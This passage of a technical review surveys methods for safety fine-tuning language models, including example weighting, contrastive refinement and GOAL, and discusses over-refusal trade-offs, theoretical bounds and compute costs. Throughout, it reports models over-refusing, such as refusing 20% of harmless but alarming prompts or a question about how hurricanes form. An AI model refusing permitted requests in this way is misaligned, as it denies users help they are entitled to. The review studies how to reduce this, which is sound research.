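Method A gives the fewest unsafe answers after the usual number of epochs, so it would look best if researchers reported only that measure. However, a developer could get the same result without weighting by training for longer. Method B gives slightly more unsafe answers than A, but it is the only method that gives fewer than equal weighting at the same rate of over-refusal. To find such differences, researchers have to train models with each method at several strengths and compare those with matching over-refusal rates.

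Methods that preserve safety can reduce a model's capability, so this is worth checking along with over-refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tests SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety, on four tasks. SafeLoRA made the Llama models safer but consistently less capable. When a Qwen model was fine-tuned on science questions, SafeLoRA lowered both its safety and accuracy.

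### A shared curve of safety and over-refusal

Lu and colleagues, who developed the semantic loss, tested whether training a model on harmful answers to avoid, without any refusals to copy, would reduce over-refusal. They compared the semantic loss, the likelihood penalty and safe demonstrations. They took models from several stages of training and tested them on XSTest, using 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 200 harmful ones.

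Early in training, the models refused few harmless prompts but were not very safe. As they became safer, they refused more harmless prompts, and the results for all three methods fell on roughly the same curve. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal, and that the training method hardly affects the trade-off. If this is generally true, weighting safety examples more heavily only moves a model further along the curve, and a developer could get the same effect by training longer.

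The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. It consists of plots for four base models, the newest from 2024, and a single over-refusal test. It also seems to cover only models trained with all 1,000 safety items, so it doesn't show whether the curves still coincide when models are trained with 100 items, where the semantic loss had its largest advantage. None of the three methods' training data included harmless requests that sound harmful.

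Lu and colleagues did try adding such requests. They suspected that models learn to refuse certain words instead of harmful requests, so they extracted the alarming words from their 1,000 harmful prompts and generated five harmless prompts for each word, 3,335 in total. They used Mixtral 8x7B to write the answers because it rarely refuses.

With these examples in the mixture, LLaMA 7B was less safe than before under both losses. When Lu and colleagues raised the penalty weight $\lambda$ to discourage harmful answers more strongly, the model began to answer in languages other than English. They blame the AI-generated training data, but models trained on the Alpaca answers, which a language model also wrote, had not switched languages. The balance of the data may matter more, since the alarming but harmless prompts outnumbered the harmful ones by more than three to one and the data included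 no safe answers to harmful requests. Switching languages may have been an easy way to avoid the harmful English words while still answering. With the Less Is Safer dataset, which balances the two kinds of request and includes safe answers, the model lost only a little safety.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal also appears in newer base models. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three of them on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At one point in training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, even had about a 10% chance of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms.

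Their explanation is that the model treats the two kinds of request as similar. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $\log P_\theta(r \mid x)$, where $r$ is a refusal. If one training step teaches the model to refuse the request $x$, with example weight $w$ and learning rate $\eta$, then for another request $x'$

$$\Delta \log P_\theta(r \mid x') \approx \eta\, w\, g(x') \cdot g(x).$$

The more closely the two gradients align, the more training the model to refuse $x$ also makes it refuse $x'$. Lu, Xu and colleagues measured a related similarity, for the first token of the answer, between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful, using 25 prompts of each kind. The similarity was high, and ordinary safety training barely changed it.

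The formula also suggests why giving every safety example the same large weight might not help. Suppose the product of the gradients is 0.8 for another harmful request and 0.5 for a harmless one. A weight of 10 raises these effects to 8 and 5, so their ratio stays the same. For small steps, a common weight therefore increases refusals of harmful and harmless requests in a fixed proportion, which fits the shared curve. Individual weights could do better if they gave more weight to refusals that have little effect on harmless requests, but this is untested.

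Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of over-refusal inside safety-trained chat models. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sounded harmful. At layer 13 of 32, the classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 86% of the time. By layer 29 this fell to 68%, so the distinction seems to become less clear in the model's later layers.

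They also found, as Zhang, He and colleagues had, that refusals push the model in a few common directions. For harmful requests with refusals, the ten strongest directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' squared size. The share was 57% when they paired the same refusals with harmless requests, and 29% for harmless requests with helpful answers. Much of the concentration therefore comes from the similarity of the refusals, but the harmful requests add to it.

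### Teaching the model the difference first

Lu, Xu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, with no answers. A loss at a middle layer makes the model's internal states more similar for prompts of the same kind and less similar for prompts of different kinds, with the largest weights on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen during this stage.

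They compared this with ordinary safety training alone and with adding XSTest's harmless prompts to the ordinary mixture. The over-refusal figures here average the four other tests, since XSTest was in the training data. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained on the ordinary mixture.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Preferred |
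|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary mixture | 28% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| | Harmless prompts added | 23% | 22.5% | 50.1% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 19% | 11.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary mixture | 5% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| | Harmless prompts added | 5% | 22.5% | 49.9% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 6% | 12.0% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary mixture | 7% | 18.3% | 50.0% |
| | Harmless prompts added | 9% | 18.3% | 49.7% |
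| | Contrastive refinement | 9% | 8.5% | 46.0% |

On the two larger models, contrastive refinement cut over-refusal by more than half while safety stayed nearly the same, so these models no longer fall on the shared curve. But their answers got somewhat worse, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 45% to 39%.

Adding the harmless prompts did not change average over-refusal on two of the three models. Even if the mixture included all 250 prompts, they would carry only about 1.2% of the total weight. Like the safety examples, these prompts are scarce, and a higher weight might have made them more effective, but Lu, Xu and colleagues did not test this.

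### Reweighting against removing the shared directions

Chen, Hao and colleagues gave harmless requests that sound harmful a much larger share. Their training set has only 500 examples: 200 refusals of harmful requests, 200 everyday instructions and 100 alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. Their method, GOAL, finds the ten strongest directions in the gradients of the refusals. It then removes those directions from the gradient $g$ of each alarming but harmless example,

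$$\tilde g = g - Pg,$$

where $Pg$ is the part of the gradient that lies along the ten directions. This looks odd at first, since it removes part of the push towards a helpful answer. But for 70% to 76% of the held-out prompts, a small step along that part would raise the log-probability of a refusal more than that of the helpful answer. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss at the last layer to separate the two kinds of request.

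Chen, Hao and colleagues tested example weights as an alternative. They gave the 200 refusals a weight of 0.75 or 0.5 and left the other examples at 1. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with over-refusal averaged over five tests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, and the last column combines 516 prompts from four other sets.

| Training | Over-refusal | Unsafe, JailbreakBench | Unsafe, other sets |
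|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Equal weights | 14.5% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Refusals weighted 0.75 | 13.1% | 9% | 6.4% |
| Refusals weighted 0.5 | 12.5% | 14% | 12.2% |
| Removing the shared directions | 12.6% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Full GOAL method | 9.1% | 4% | 1.4% |

Halving the weight of the refusals reduced over-refusal by 2 points but raised unsafe answers by about 10. Removing the shared directions instead gave almost the same over-refusal with far fewer unsafe answers.

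Halving the weight of refusals also has much the same effect as doubling the weight of all other examples, because Adam's updates depend little on the overall scale of the loss. Those other examples include alarming but harmless requests, so halving partly tests the effect of giving such requests more weight. But it also gives everyday instructions more weight, and neither study raised the weight of the alarming but harmless requests alone.

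Training with equal weights produced about four fifths of GOAL's total reduction in over-refusal, so most of the benefit came from training on a balanced set with correct answers. The 100 alarming but harmless requests made up a fifth of that set, which may explain why they helped here but helped so little in the mixture of 20,000. The models also differ, since Llama-2-7B-Chat had already learned to refuse.

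Three human raters checked 200 responses from each method to see whether lower refusal rates came with useful answers. They judged 76.0% of GOAL's responses both compliant and useful, compared with 66.5% after training with equal weights. Newer models have less room to improve. Qwen3-8B refused 7.3% of the harmless test prompts before any of this training, 6.2% after training with equal weights and 4.7% with GOAL.

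### Bounds on the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse the trade-off mathematically. They consider a model that minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where each term is an average over its own data. Here $\lambda$ is the total weight of the safety data relative to the task data. For 72 safety examples among 7,168 mathematics problems, an example weight of 10 gives $\lambda = 0.1$ and a weight of 100 gives $\lambda = 1$.

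The theory makes two assumptions. The size of the model's log-probabilities never exceeds some constant $C$, and the model is flexible enough to reproduce the desired answers to every prompt exactly. The safety gap is the model's extra loss on the original safety training data, compared with the lowest possible loss. It satisfies

$$\text{safety gap} \le \frac{2C}{\lambda} + \text{mismatch}.$$

The mismatch grows as the prompts and answers in the developer's safety set differ more from those in the original safety data. It doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the bound doesn't guarantee that heavier weights can make up for an unrepresentative safety set.

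The capability gap is the same kind of extra loss on the task data:

$$\text{capability gap} \le \lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both sets}} \hat D(x)\,\text{KL}\bigl(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\bigr).$$

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat D(x)$ is how common the prompt is in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much its answers differ between the two sets. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the first term of the safety bound and doubles the capability bound.

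Both results are upper limits, so they don't prove that more safety must reduce capability. If the two sets share no prompts, the capability bound is zero whatever the weight, as in the perfect-fit objection. Refusals and school mathematics problems share no prompts, so the theory predicts no loss in mathematics. It also can't explain over-refusal, because it assumes that a model can learn any answer to any prompt and so leaves out the spread from one prompt to another that Lu, Xu and colleagues measured.

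Chen, Shen and colleagues also analyse a strategy that needs no safety data and keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of the original model's. The safety gap can then grow by at most that distance times the sensitivity of the safety loss to parameter changes. In their experiments, the model could learn less under this constraint than when it was trained on safety data.

The experiments followed the pattern of the bounds, but the "safety" data was Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, not refusals. Alpaca prompts were a better substitute for Orca when the answers came from GPT-4 than when they came from an older model. Capability fell least on a code-editing task, which has little in common with Orca. These results support using safety data that resembles the original, but they don't measure how often a model refuses.

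### Computing time

Methods that score finished examples before training are usually cheap. In full fine-tuning, a training step takes roughly three times the computation of a forward pass, in which the model only computes its probabilities. Two epochs of training therefore cost about six forward passes per example, and scoring each example once adds about a sixth. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* gives measured times for 5,000 SlimOrca examples:

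| Method | Selection | Fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | none | 38 min 19 s | 38 min 19 s |
| DSIR | 5 s | 17 min 33 s | 17 min 38 s |
| SAFT | 7 s | 33 min 56 s | 34 min 3 s |
| SEAL | 4 min 56 s | 33 min 56 s | 38 min 52 s |
| SOT | 11 min 8 s | 33 min 56 s | 45 min 4 s |

The four selection methods keep 80% of the data, which shortens fine-tuning and offsets some or all of the selection time. Fine-tuning on the DSIR selection probably took so little time because the selected examples were shorter. The seven seconds for SAFT seem too short to include the forward passes that produce the internal states. SOT needed the most memory during selection, at 30.6 GB compared with 27.4 GB for ordinary fine-tuning.

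Methods that train extra copies of the model need more computing resources. SEAL used only 22.8 GB of memory in this test, which suggests that the test used the version with one copy. The two-copy version would roughly double the computation for learning the example weights, but with LoRA it would not double the memory, because both copies can share the frozen parameters. The frozen reference model in DPO takes less computation because it needs only forward passes, and a developer can run those once and store the results.

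Per-example gradients can take a great deal of memory. For a model with eight billion parameters, one full gradient at two bytes per number takes 16 GB, so storing 200 would take 3.2 TB. Chen, Hao and colleagues avoided this by using LoRA in only about a third of the layers. Finding the shared directions took 2.2 minutes, and training took 9.55 minutes instead of 9.53, so the whole run took 23% longer. The training code already processed one example at a time, so keeping the gradients separate added almost no computation. It would add more with larger batches.

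Generating the model's own answers, as DataRx and SafeSteer do, is also slow, because the model writes one token at a time. A 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes in sequence to write, but only one to score. Generating many answers in parallel recovers much of the lost speed. DataRx generates answers once for each candidate in the pool, while SafeSteer generates them throughout training.

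### Choosing the weight with little safety data

Tuning can easily take more computation than any of these calculations, because each weight a developer tries requires another fine-tuning run. At 38 minutes per run, ten weights would take more than six hours. The best weight also varies between models. With 300 safety items, Lu and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 1.05$ for Mistral 7B and $\lambda = 4.0$ for LLaMA 7B. Lu, Xu and colleagues used strengths from 0.1 to 3.0 to reach similar levels of safety on their three models with SCANS, a rival method that adds a refusal signal to the model's internal states.

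Choosing between models trained with different weights also takes safety data. Suppose a developer with 72 safety examples sets 20 aside for this. Even if a model answers all 20 safely, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe answers is 14%. To reliably tell a rate of 10% from one of 5%, the developer would need about 430 prompts for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.

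Trying many weights makes this worse. If ten weights all gave a true rate of 10%, and their results on the 20 prompts were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one looked perfectly safe. The developer would pick that weight and overestimate its safety. Cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data each time, makes fuller use of the examples, but with five parts and ten weights it takes 50 runs, or about 32 hours.

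For common kinds of harm, a developer can avoid most of this problem. Comparing weights requires only prompts and a judge, not written refusals, and researchers have published thousands of harmful prompts as well as harmless ones that sound harmful. The problem remains for a new or specialised policy if no public prompts test the rule that the safety examples are meant to teach. The developer could then use public data to choose the total weight of the safety set, and keep that total when switching to the scarce examples. In Lu and colleagues' results, the best total weight changed much less with the number of examples than the best weight per example did, but nobody has tested whether a total chosen for one policy works for another.
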